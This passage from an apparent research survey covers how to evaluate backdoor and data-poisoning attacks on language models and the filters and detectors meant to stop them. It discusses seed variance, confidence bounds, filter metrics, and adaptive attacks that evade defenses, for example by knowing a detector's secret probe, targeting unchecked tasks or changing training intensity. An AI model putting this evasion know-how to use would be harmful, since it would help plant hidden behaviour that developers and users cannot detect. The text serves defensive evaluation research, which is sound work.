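The spread between runs also depends on how close the attack is to working. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to detect prompts that try to override an AI system's instructions. The backdoor made it label such prompts harmless when they began with a reference to a certain internet standard. In a first series with one seed, the ASR was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. Lelle then trained three models at each count from 15 to 24, with results such as these:

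| Poison count | Mean ASR | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |

The dip at 22 is almost certainly noise, since an extra poisoned example should not weaken the attack by ten points. The spread shrinks suddenly at 23 partly because rates close to 100% have little room to vary. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. By the usual formula, which assumes normally distributed results, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

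Lelle attributes the spread to the choice of examples to poison. That may be right, but the same seed also set the data order and the random starting values of the added LoRA matrices. To separate these causes, researchers need to change one while holding the others fixed.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues compared retraining with resampling on 18 attack settings. Their detection score, the share of responses with the same new wording, changed by a median of 3.9 points with a new training seed and 3.3 points when they sampled new answers without retraining, so retraining typically added little variation. The larger swings in *PoisonForge* came from seeds that changed the data, and *PoisonForge* suggests that the wording of particular poisoned examples may be the cause.

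Results also vary between models fine-tuned on clean data. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model five times on the same harmless data and tested each version on 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. If the five models had been equally safe, random sampling of answers would typically have produced a range of less than five points. This was the most extreme case in their 2025 experiments. Still, a clean-trained control is only one of the models that training could have produced, so a five-point increase over a single control may not be due to the attack.

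How researchers summarize repeated runs also matters. For their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues show the lowest and highest of three runs. A fourth run would have a 50% chance of falling outside that range, even though the range looks like a margin of error. For fine-tuning, they highlight the median of five runs and also plot the individual results, which are important because a median can hide failures. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time in three runs and never in the other two, the median is 90%.

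### What zero successes rule out

Papers on defenses often report an ASR of 0%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If an attack fails in all of 300 trials, its true success rate could still be about 1%. With Kim and Lee's defense, none of 218 answers was rude, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

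Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and shows that a test with no harmful answers gives little information about rare behavior. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a defense has halved a harm rate of 0.1%. Getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts is 77% as likely at the old rate as at the new one, so that result is only weak evidence that the defense worked. The same result would be strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%.

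The bound applies only to the kind of input tested. Thousands of clean answers to ordinary prompts can't be used to bound how often a backdoor works when the trigger is present. The trials also have to be independent. Three answers to each of 100 prompts make 300 trials, but if the answers to each prompt always agree, there are effectively only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 1%. The bound is weaker still if the judge misses some payloads.

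A defense's failure rate across training runs needs its own confidence bound, because testing each model on more prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few runs. If a defense removes the backdoor in all three training runs that the researchers try, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound). If it succeeds in five runs out of five, the rate could still be as high as 45%.

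### Comparing defenses on the same models

Researchers can compare two defenses much more precisely by applying both to the same poisoned models. Some training runs produce a stubborn backdoor and others a weak one, and a paired comparison removes this difference. Here is an invented example with the ASR left after each defense:

| Training seed | Defense A | Defense B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
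| 1 | 10% | 6% | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 18% | 7 |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| 4 | 55% | 47% | 8 |
| 5 | 70% | 64% | 6 |
| Mean | 40% | 34% | 6 |

If the researchers treat the columns as unrelated groups, the 95% interval for the difference is 6 ± 34 points, and B may well be worse than A. If they analyze the five differences, the interval is 6 ± 2 and B is clearly better. The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference:

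variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The more closely the two results rise and fall together, the larger their covariance and the smaller the error of the comparison. Miller recommends pairing by test question for the same reason. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates the gain on a set of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 points, while pairing and averaging over repeated answers can reduce the error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

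For yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test uses only the cases where two methods disagree. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues used it to compare ways of finding the task that an attacker had targeted in 108 poisoned models. Their method put the right task on its shortlist for 38 models where a method based on the models' internal states did not, and the reverse happened once. If neither method were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely. Against another method, the split was 8 to 12, which could easily happen by chance.

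Paired comparisons can still give different results under different training seeds. Sun and colleagues also shortened the poisoned answers in eight attacks on a long writing task, keeping every mention of the target, and used the same poisoned text with three training seeds. The median ASR change between the original and shortened versions was 18, 17 and 31 points for the three seeds. Seven of the eight attacks improved with the first seed, while four improved and four got worse with the second. All eight improved with the third, so a researcher who had used only that seed would have reported a uniform benefit.

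### Prompts that come in groups

Test prompts often come in families, such as five wordings of one question or ten examples of one task. A model that shows the payload on one member of a family will probably show it on the others, so 500 such prompts carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. For families of m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ,

effective number of prompts = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

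If the 500 prompts are 100 questions, each worded five ways, and ρ is 0.6, they give about as much information as 147 independent prompts. The margin calculated earlier would grow from 4.2 points to 7.8.

On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The simplest remedy is to resample whole families of related items when estimating the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

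The spillover test in *PoisonForge* uses 500 outputs, from ten prompts on each of 50 tasks. In the worst configuration, 33 outputs contained the payload. They could have come from 33 different tasks, which would mean the payload leaks a little into many tasks, or from only four, which would mean it leaks heavily into a few. In the second case, a different choice of tasks could have given a rate near zero or several times higher.

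Trained models can also come in families. The 108 models in *Localize-and-Detect* cover 36 kinds of attack, each at three poison counts, so Sun and colleagues also resampled by kind of attack for the comparison with the 8-to-12 split. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 12 points in favor of the other method to 4.6 points in favor of theirs.

### The best configuration or the average

*PoisonForge* reports a mean ASR of 38.8% on poems across 16 versions of the attack on each of its 12 models. It also reports that, for 11 of the 12 models, the version with the highest ASR exceeded 70%.

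The mean depends on which versions the researchers included. Eight of the 16 versions mention the target once in each poisoned answer, and the other eight mention it five times. An attacker can choose to use five mentions, and the mean for those versions is 54%. Adding more weak versions to the benchmark would lower the overall mean without making any model safer. Sun and colleagues warn that testing a single configuration may underestimate a model's vulnerability, which is a good reason to report maxima.

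The highest ASR among several configurations tends to be an overestimate, because the top configuration is often one that got lucky. Suppose all 16 versions had a true ASR of 60%, and results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best would score about 69% on average, or about 88% if the standard deviation were 16 points. Luck probably explains much less of the maxima in *PoisonForge*, where the versions really do differ. For example, five mentions outperformed one on average in all three seeds of the repeat experiment. Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the best configuration from one set of runs, then retraining it with new seeds and reporting only the new results.

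It makes sense to take the maximum result over choices the attacker controls, such as the wording of the poison, and the average over things the attacker can't influence, such as the developer's training seed. The attacker's goal can limit those choices. Years were the easiest targets to plant in *PoisonForge*, but someone who wants to promote a particular singer can't switch to a year, so the relevant figure for that attacker is the best result for names. Similarly, an attacker who only supplies data can't choose the training recipe, including the learning rate that makes the attack work.

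Lelle's attacker has more control, because they train the model and publish it for others to download. They can train many versions, test each one and release the best. If one training run in three produces a strong backdoor, ten runs have a 98% chance of producing at least one. The maximum over seeds is therefore the right measure of this threat, but it would be badly misleading for an attacker who poisons someone else's dataset.

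Hu and colleagues report both the success rate of a single attempt on the finished model and the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts works. A payload that appears in 1% of answers to every prompt would score 1% on the first measure and 28% on the second. The second measure is appropriate if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the first if the attacker gets one chance.

### When retraining is too costly

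Researchers who can make only a few extra runs should use them where the outcome is least certain. Souly and colleagues did this when they paid to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's interface. In the smaller training sets, they ran most settings of their language-switching attack twice and added a third run around 40 to 60 poisoned examples, where results varied more. In the largest set, they ran the settings in that range twice and the others once. Uneven repetition is reasonable as long as the paper gives the number of runs behind each point.

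Another option is to estimate the spread from smaller experiments and apply it to the large one. If small models trained with the same data and recipe vary by 8 points between seeds, a single run of a large model should be given a margin of at least 16 points. The estimate should come from settings with a similar ASR, since Lelle's standard deviation fell from 21.7 points to 2.4 when one more poisoned example raised the ASR to nearly 100%. This method still assumes that large models vary as much as small ones.

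Researchers can also repeat only the last stage of training, which takes the least compute, starting from the same earlier checkpoint. This measures the randomness of that stage but misses any variation from earlier stages. Several checkpoints from one run cannot replace several runs, because they share the same training history.

A single run can still support a narrower claim. At a poison rate of 0.1%, one of Hu and colleagues' models ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 22.5% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 24.2% after DPO and 20.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This shows that a backdoor can survive all three stages, but a four-point drop in one model isn't enough to tell whether the last stage tends to weaken it.

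## Evaluating filters for poisoned data

A developer who suspects poison can try to remove it before training by using a filter that scores how suspicious each example looks, then discarding every example above a cutoff. Researchers know which examples they poisoned, so they can easily measure how well a filter separates poison from clean data, but this does not show whether a model trained on the remaining data is safe.

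### Five ways to score a filter

Recall is the share of the poison that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of the clean data that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are actually poison. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives a missed poisoned example and a wrongly flagged clean one the same weight. Most developers would give the missed one more weight, because losing one clean example out of thousands does almost no harm, while a few missed poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor.

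All four numbers depend on the cutoff, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a random poisoned example gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used it on examples of insecure code that make a model behave badly in general after training on them. They scored each example by comparing its gradient, the change it would make to the model in training, with the gradients of harmful answers. The AUROC for telling insecure code from matched secure code was 0.865 with a Mistral model but only 0.604 with a Qwen model.

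Filters with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose filter A scores 90% of the poison above every clean example and the rest below every clean example, while filter B scores all the poison just below the top tenth of the clean data. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. Filter A can catch 90% of the poison without losing any clean data, but filter B catches none until the developer has discarded a tenth of the clean data.

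### The effect of the poison rate

If r is the poison rate, a share r × recall of the whole dataset is poison that the filter flags, and a share (1 − r) × false positive rate is clean data that it flags. Therefore

precision = r × recall / (r × recall + (1 − r) × false positive rate)

The table applies a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate to 52,000 examples, the size of the Alpaca dataset:

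| | 250 poisoned (0.48%) | 5,200 poisoned (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples flagged | 238 | 4,940 |
| Clean examples flagged | 2,587 | 2,340 |
| Precision | 8% | 68% |
| F1 | 15% | 79% |
| Poisoned examples left | 12 | 260 |

At the lower rate, the filter flags about 2,825 examples, of which only one in twelve is poison. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.46% for half of the flagged examples to be poison. A paper that tests only at a 10% poisoning rate would report a precision of 68% for the same filter.

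Rates that high are common in tests. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 10% by default. Its filter caught all the poison at every rate tested, but its average F1 was 92% at 10% poison and 82% at rates of 5% or less.

A high poison rate can also make a filter look less useful than it is. In the right-hand column, the filter leaves 260 poisoned examples, more than the 250 that the other dataset contained before filtering. The rough formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their compliance attack predicts that the filter would cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 86% to 15% in the other dataset, where it leaves 12 poisoned examples. With the 260 left in the right-hand column, the predicted ASR is still 86%.

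### Retraining on what remains

Recall doesn't show whether the remaining poison is enough for the attack to work, because the number of examples an attack needs varies with the payload and the training recipe. Zhao and colleagues ran an earlier filter, GraCeFul, on 3,401 question-and-answer examples, 340 of which contained a rare-word trigger and a malicious link. GraCeFul missed 39 of the 340, but the model trained on the remaining data never produced the link, whereas a model trained without filtering produced it 85% of the time. Another filter, CUBE, caught all 340 and also brought attack success to zero, but judging by its F1, it discarded about 620 clean examples. Ranking by recall would put CUBE first, although GraCeFul stopped the attack equally well and discarded no clean data.

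Thirty-nine poisoned examples would have been more than enough in other experiments, such as Souly and colleagues' compliance attack, which needed only about 20. The decisive test of a filter is therefore to train a model on the filtered data, with the same recipe and seeds as the undefended model, and measure attack success.

The test also has to use the whole dataset that the developer plans to train on, because similar clean data can strengthen poison. Clarke and colleagues found this with number lists and with 600 poisoned examples that gave outdated names for birds. Trained on the 600 examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered triggered prompts like a person from the 19th century about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean bird-name examples raised the rate to 72%.

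### Controls for lost data

Removing data changes a model even if none of it is poison, so a filter needs to be compared with random removal of the same number of examples. On average, random removal lowers the poison count in proportion to the data removed and leaves the poison rate unchanged. A filter that does no better is identifying poisoned examples no better than chance.

A filter proposed by Wan and colleagues in 2023 did no better than random removal in a later test. They had suggested discarding the examples with the highest loss, the ones the model predicts worst, because their models learned ordinary tasks faster than the poison. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tried this against poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about chosen groups, such as men or lawyers. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them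 poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so about 1% of the remaining 5,000 examples would still have been poisoned.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned answers were easy for it to predict. If so, the filter may still work against payloads that are new to the model.

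A filter can do worse than chance. In one of the image-classifier experiments in *SAGE* (2026), a defense called EPIC removed about 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet and caught 87 of the 250 poisoned ones. The full training set has 100,000 images, so if the experiment used all of it, removing the same number at random would have caught about 100.

*TraceGuard* (2026), which covers models that link images with text, uses a fuller set of controls. It compares models retrained, with three matched seeds, on the filtered data, on data with the same number of examples removed at random, and on data with exactly the poison removed, which is the best any filter could do. Against one attack, the filter raised performance on the ordinary task from 39.5% to 50.3%, while random removal gave 39.8%, so the improvement came from which examples the filter removed rather than how many.

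Researchers also need to check what kinds of clean data a filter discards. If a filter discards all 500 Welsh examples in a set of 52,000, it removes less than 1% of the data, but the model may lose most of its ability to use Welsh. An average over English benchmarks would not show this loss.

Reddy and colleagues tested filters by removing 20% of Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset with 939,343 examples. They were looking for ordinary examples that weaken safety, not planted poison, but filters for poison can be tested the same way. Their gradient filter removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2% of three mathematics subsets, while a language-model judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each. The gradient filter also removed more examples with Python error messages, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Across three training seeds, it lowered a jailbreak's success rate on Qwen from 47.7%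 to 37%, while the judge lowered it only to 47.3%. The gradient filter also did better than random removal, and scores on general, coding, mathematics and medical tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

### Phantom Transfer's defenses

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues retrained models after every defense they tested. The poison consisted of short, ordinary-looking answers that Gemma-3 wrote when instructed to favor a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom). Before applying any defense, the researchers deleted answers that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, or in which GPT-5.1-mini found a trace of favor toward it in any of three ratings. One of the remaining answers explains an API as "A software intermediary." The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 on these data, and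 counted an attack as successful if the model named the target as its favorite.

One of the paper's 11 defenses is a control that removes a random 10% of the examples. Two others are word-frequency filters, which discard examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The basic version uses ordinary Alpaca answers as the reference. The fully informed version uses clean answers that Gemma-3 wrote without the orders, so the poison is the only difference.

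Two more defenses use GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. The basic judge reads up to 1,000 examples, guesses what an attacker might be promoting, and checks every example for it. The fully informed judge receives the target, a description of the attack and a list of signs to look for. Another defense has GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer. In the UK data, for example, it changed "bin liners" to "trash bags".

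The researchers first checked that the filters could detect poisoned data. Both basic filters found every example with the trigger "BadMagick" in a standard backdoor dataset. In a dataset of answers about Israeli dishes, the informed judge found all the poison, while the informed word filter found none. Against Phantom Transfer, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poison. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poison, compared with 7.8% of the clean data.

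Retraining gave these averages over four targets and four models, with the first row calculated from the individual results:

| Defense | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7% |
| Random removal of 10% | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, basic | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, fully informed | 52.8% |
| Judge, basic | 53.3% |
| Judge, fully informed | 47.7% |
| Rewriting every answer | 35.9% |

Models trained on clean data named the target less than 1% of the time.

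Random removal has no obvious way of strengthening the attack, so the five-point rise in ASR is probably noise from training each model only once. That makes it hard to tell how well the informed judge works. ASR was lower with the judge than with random removal in 14 of the 16 pairings of target and model, but lower than with no defense in only 9.

Rewriting clearly helped, beating random removal in 15 of the 16 pairings and lowering the average by about 20 points. For GPT-4.1 mini and Reagan, the rate was 24% after rewriting and 78% after random removal. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from rewriting and the informed judge "marginal". That understates the effect of rewriting, although a model that names the target 36% of the time is still far from clean.

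The other five defenses were tested only on GPT-4.1 mini. Four look for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text, and they left attack success between 30% and 82%. The fifth is a classifier trained on labeled poison from these four attacks, which no real defender would have. It reduced the Stalin attack's success from 65% to 0%, but left the other three attacks at 34% to 56%.

The classifier left only 4,266 to 11,965 examples for training, depending on the target, and the researchers did not train on random samples of those sizes for comparison. But lost data alone probably doesn't explain the Stalin result, because the Reagan attack still succeeded 56% of the time with 7,549 examples left, fewer than the 9,346 in the Stalin set.

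The main limitation is that every example in these datasets was poisoned, so whatever a filter left was still 100% poison. This attack seems to depend on the percentage of poison, so a defense like the classifier might do much better on a mixed dataset. The word filters and judges probably would not, because they barely detected the poison. A backdoor version of the attack, in which half the data was clean, also survived the informed judge and rewriting.

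The defense tests used only preferences as payloads, so the results don't show whether other poison, such as examples that teach insecure code, could be as hard to detect. The short answers also limit the attack to datasets where a developer wants brevity.

### Choosing a cutoff without labeled poison

Researchers can try every cutoff and report the one with the best F1, but a developer can't choose a cutoff this way without knowing which examples are poisoned. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used gradients from a middle layer, the best cutoff gave an F1 of 95%, while the cutoff their method chose automatically gave 18%. Flagging every example would also give an F1 of 18% when 10% of the data is poisoned.

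One solution is to set the cutoff on data known to be clean. Draganov and colleagues set their basic word filter to flag at most 5% of the public dataset Dolly, and it flagged 3.6% of their own clean data. The false positive rate carried over fairly well here, but it could change much more on data less like Dolly. This method also controls only the false positive rate and doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

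Another way to evaluate a filter is to have it flag a fixed share of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and set several filters to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true poison rate. Most of the filter configurations caught no poisoned examples, while flagging 2% at random would have caught two on average. A real developer wouldn't know the poison rate, so would have had less information for setting the filters.

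Zhao and colleagues' automatic method looks for a gap between a cluster of low scores and a cluster of high ones, and uses a fixed cutoff if it finds none. Such a method should be tested on clean data, where it should remove almost nothing. Theirs discarded between 0.06% and 10.6% of each of four clean datasets. GraCeFul, which also sorts examples into clusters, discarded 48% of one of those datasets.

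A developer who has already found some poison can use it to look for more, but this doesn't help with an attack that nobody has noticed. In *SAGE*, two verified poisoned images were enough to find most of the rest in three attacks, as long as the verified clean images covered the classes evenly.

### The cost of human review

Reviewers can check the flagged examples and return the clean ones to the training set. At one minute each, checking the 2,825 flagged examples in the earlier calculation would take 47 hours, compared with 867 hours for the whole dataset. Reviewers could restore up to 2,587 clean examples, about 5% of the data.

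Reviewers who check the flagged examples could undo much of the filter's benefit. If they recognize 90% of the poison they see, they put 24 poisoned examples back into the training data, which still contains the 12 that the filter missed. Souly and colleagues' formula predicts an attack success rate of 82% with 36 poisoned examples, compared with 15% with 12. A developer with data to spare would do better to discard everything the filter flagged.

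Reviewers also can't estimate recall from the flagged examples alone. The 12 missed examples are among more than 49,000 that the filter passed, so a reviewer would have to read about 4,000 of those to find one.

Al Mamun and colleagues consider manual inspection impractical at scale, but suggest that people could check only the refusals, since safety training needs just a few hundred of them. In their dataset of 10,000 examples, with 3% safety examples and 1% poison, reviewers would read roughly 400. This works only if the developer can guess what kind of payload to look for and a person can recognize it. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers, but their poisoned answers looked harmless even to the researchers themselves.

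## Testing defenses against attackers who know them

Most of the filters described so far were tested on poison that wasn't designed to evade them. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense being tested. ONION shows why evaluations need adaptive attacks. It looks for odd words, so an attacker who knows this will choose a trigger made of ordinary ones.

Tests against earlier attacks are still useful. If a developer applies a new filter to a dataset collected years ago, anyone who poisoned that data could not have known about the filter, so the methods available to them are the right ones to test. The test results become outdated once the filter is public and the developer adds new data.

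### Defenses that had passed weaker tests

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five filters that remove unusual examples before training. One, for instance, discards examples far from their class average, and another discards examples far from their nearest neighbors. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, but the new attacks they designed with the filters in mind did. With 3% poisoned data and the filters in place, the new attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a movie-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

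The filters judged how unusual each example was, which works well against random errors in data. But an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that each one looks normal. Discarding examples with a high loss under the trained model didn't solve the problem either, because poisoned examples need not have a high loss. The experiments used linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models, and the attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The results therefore don't predict how often a real attack on a chatbot would succeed, but they show that five reasonable filters can all pass the standard tests and still fail a harder one.

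Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model, showed that tests described as adaptive can still be weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no papers on such defenses included adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They broke all thirteen defenses they chose from leading conferences, although almost all of these had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

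Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Others had optimized an objective that poorly matched the attack's success, so the attack could have failed even if the optimization had worked perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace studying each defense individually. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same weakness in defenses against jailbreaks and similar attacks on language models. Its adaptive attacks beat most of these defenses more than 90% of the time.

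### The attacker commits first

A jailbreaker can try prompts on a defended model until one works, but a poisoning attacker has to act before the defender does. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes poisoning as a game in which the attacker chooses the poisoned examples and the defender then trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The attacker can't revise the poison after seeing the defender's response.

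In that game, the attacker still has full knowledge of the defender's algorithm. A real developer can choose a filter after the data has arrived, perhaps one that did not exist when the attacker uploaded the poison. An attacker who starts two years before training therefore has to guess at more of the defense than one who starts a week before. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures an attack by how early it starts and how long it lasts, while most work measures only the number of poisoned examples.

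The defender can easily lose this advantage by using the same published filter for years. Updating a defense with newly collected examples is also risky because attackers can poison the updates, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows. A backdoor also gives the attacker a later chance to act, because someone still has to write the prompt that contains the trigger. A defense that screens prompts at run time has to withstand both the poison and whatever the attacker adds to the prompt.

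Poisoning attacks also take longer to test than jailbreaks, because the attacker has to train a model for each attempt, whereas a jailbreaker learns within seconds whether a prompt worked. At half an hour per run, as in *PoisonForge*, 1,000 attempts would occupy one GPU for about three weeks. Even with linear classifiers, Koh and colleagues had to find approximations that avoided repeated training, because changing a poisoned example affects the test error only through the model that the defender trains.

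Researchers who report that their adaptive poisoning attack failed may therefore have tried only a handful of versions. A handful of failures is much weaker evidence for a defense than thousands of failed jailbreak prompts would be. Checking whether poison gets past a filter is often quick, however. GradSentry, the filter by Zhao and colleagues, takes at most 50 milliseconds per example, so it can score 36,000 examples within half an hour. It takes much longer to find out whether the examples that pass still plant the backdoor.

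### Method, settings and secrets

To test a defense, researchers have to decide how much the attacker knows about it. The attacker might know the general method, which is usually public, and settings such as the cutoff, which attackers can often guess from published defaults. A defense may also use a secret, which the defender can hide and can replace if it leaks.

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense called BEAT against attackers who knew different things about it. BEAT looks for triggers in prompts sent to a finished model. It joins each prompt to a probe, a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model tends to stop refusing the probe. To detect this, BEAT samples the first ten tokens of several answers to the probe, with and without the user's prompt, and measures how much the two sets differ.

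The table gives the AUROC for telling triggered prompts from others. All the attacks are on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Attacker | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard attack | 0.998 |
| Poisons 10 training examples instead of 50 | Above 0.99 |
| Uses a sentence structure as the trigger | 0.937 |
| Limits the backdoor to one class of harmful requests | 0.997 |
| Spreads the harmful answer over several replies | 0.999 |
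| Also manipulates the prompt at run time | 0.886 |
| Exploits the number of tokens that BEAT reads | 0.474 |
| Knows the probe | 0.426 |

In these tests, attackers who knew only the defense's method did little damage, but those who exploited a setting or knew the secret reduced BEAT to slightly worse than guessing.

When the defender sampled 50 tokens instead of ten, the AUROC in the second-to-last row recovered to 0.961. Yi and colleagues therefore call BEAT resistant to that attack, but they did not test an attacker who expected the defender to sample 50. Sampling more than ten tokens also made BEAT gradually less accurate against ordinary attacks.

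They call the last row unrealistic because the number of possible probes is practically infinite and the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. This is a reasonable defense of the method, but the probe in their experiments was much less secret. They drew ten candidates from a public collection of harmful requests and chose the one that the model refused most consistently. An attacker who knew the collection and the selection rule would have far fewer probes to consider. No row covers an attacker who knows the method and its defaults but has to guess the probe, although this is probably the most realistic of the informed attackers.

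Another test varied how hard the attacker tried to avoid detection. It assumes the attacker controls the training, as when someone publishes a finished model. As the effort increased, attack success fell from 60% to 15% and BEAT's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.800. Yi and colleagues rightly describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, but the two numbers don't show which level of effort works best. That depends on how many triggered requests both get a harmful answer and pass the screen. Suppose one attack gets harmful answers to 60 of 100 triggered requests and the screen catches 57 of those 60, while another gets harmful answers to 15 and the screen catches eight. The second attack has a lower success rate but produces seven harmful answers after screening, compared with three for the first.

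### When the adaptive attack fails

GradSentry passed all its adaptive tests. It measures how evenly each example's gradient is spread over its 16 strongest directions:

score = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

Here pⱼ is the relative strength of direction j. The score is 0 if a single direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples tend to score higher.

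The adaptive attacker knew which score the filter uses, how it sets its cutoff and which part of the model it examines, and tried to make the poison look more like ordinary data. This attack was tested at two strengths on each of four datasets. Without the filter, the attacks succeeded 66% to nearly 100% of the time. The filter caught every poisoned example in all eight tests, and the attack success rate fell to zero.

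The attacker knew a lot but couldn't change the trigger or the malicious output, an invitation to click on a link. Zhao and colleagues explain that this output produces a distinctive gradient, which changes elsewhere in the example can't hide. Their test therefore held fixed the feature that exposes the poison. It provides evidence that the filter works against attackers who insist on that output, but little evidence about an attacker who wants the model to favor a brand and can word that preference in many ways.

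Zhao and colleagues first conclude from the eight results that any change that keeps a backdoor effective also keeps it detectable. They later describe a stronger attacker who would directly minimize the score, but they leave that test for future work and limit their claim to the variants they tried. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim. They also report only recall and related measures, so readers can't tell whether the attack moved the poison close to the cutoff or hardly moved it.

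In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues had difficulty testing their detector against attackers who knew about it, because the adaptive attacks mostly stopped working. The detector flags a finished model if some new wording recurs in at least 60% of its responses on a task. The attacker knew this and varied the planted wording. The researchers trained 12 such models, using two versions of the attack in six settings. Attack success fell in every model, by a median of 56 percentage points, and only two attacks still counted as successful. The detector caught both, one by a margin of four responses out of 90.

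Two detections out of two are compatible with an evasion rate of up to 78%, by the formula used earlier for zero successes. Sun and colleagues say that the absence of evasions does not show resistance. In two of the six settings, the attack had failed even before the attacker adapted. The researchers also designed the attacks before settling on the final detection rule, so the attacker didn't know exactly what rule to evade.

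An attacker who knew less about the detector had done better in an earlier round of three models. Two of those attacks succeeded, and one of the two escaped detection. Its most common planted wording appeared in 42% of responses, down from 92%. That attack planted a year, whereas the attacks on the 12 later models all planted names, which have few natural alternatives. The choice of what to plant may have mattered more than the attacker's knowledge of the detector.

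Some results from the main experiments show the detector's limits better than the 12 adaptive models do. The detector missed two of the three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verse, because it ignores words that the original model already uses on the task. When Sun and colleagues removed the targeted task from the list of tasks to check, the detector classified 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean. An attacker who knew the list could therefore usually avoid detection by targeting a task that isn't on it.

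### Changing only the training

An attacker may not need to know the detector to evade it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) kept the triggers and payloads the same but varied how intensively a model learned the poison by changing the poison rate, learning rate and length of training. They tested three detectors. Two search for an input that flips the model's answers, and the third is a classifier trained to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of backdoored models.

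The researchers compared moderate training with a more aggressive and a more conservative version, using two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Each of these two versions made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the most extreme case, the weight-based classifier's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0% on one dataset.

The count alone is not conclusive, since 18 coin tosses give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. But one detector already missed nearly every moderately trained model on one of the datasets, so it had little room to get worse there. The explanations are also convincing. In the case Yan and colleagues examined closely, aggressive training left few clues around the true trigger to guide a search. Conservative training left the clues, but the model responded so weakly to the trigger that a detector could find the trigger without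 recognizing it. The weight-based classifier had learned from models trained with typical settings, and aggressive training produced weights unlike any of theirs.

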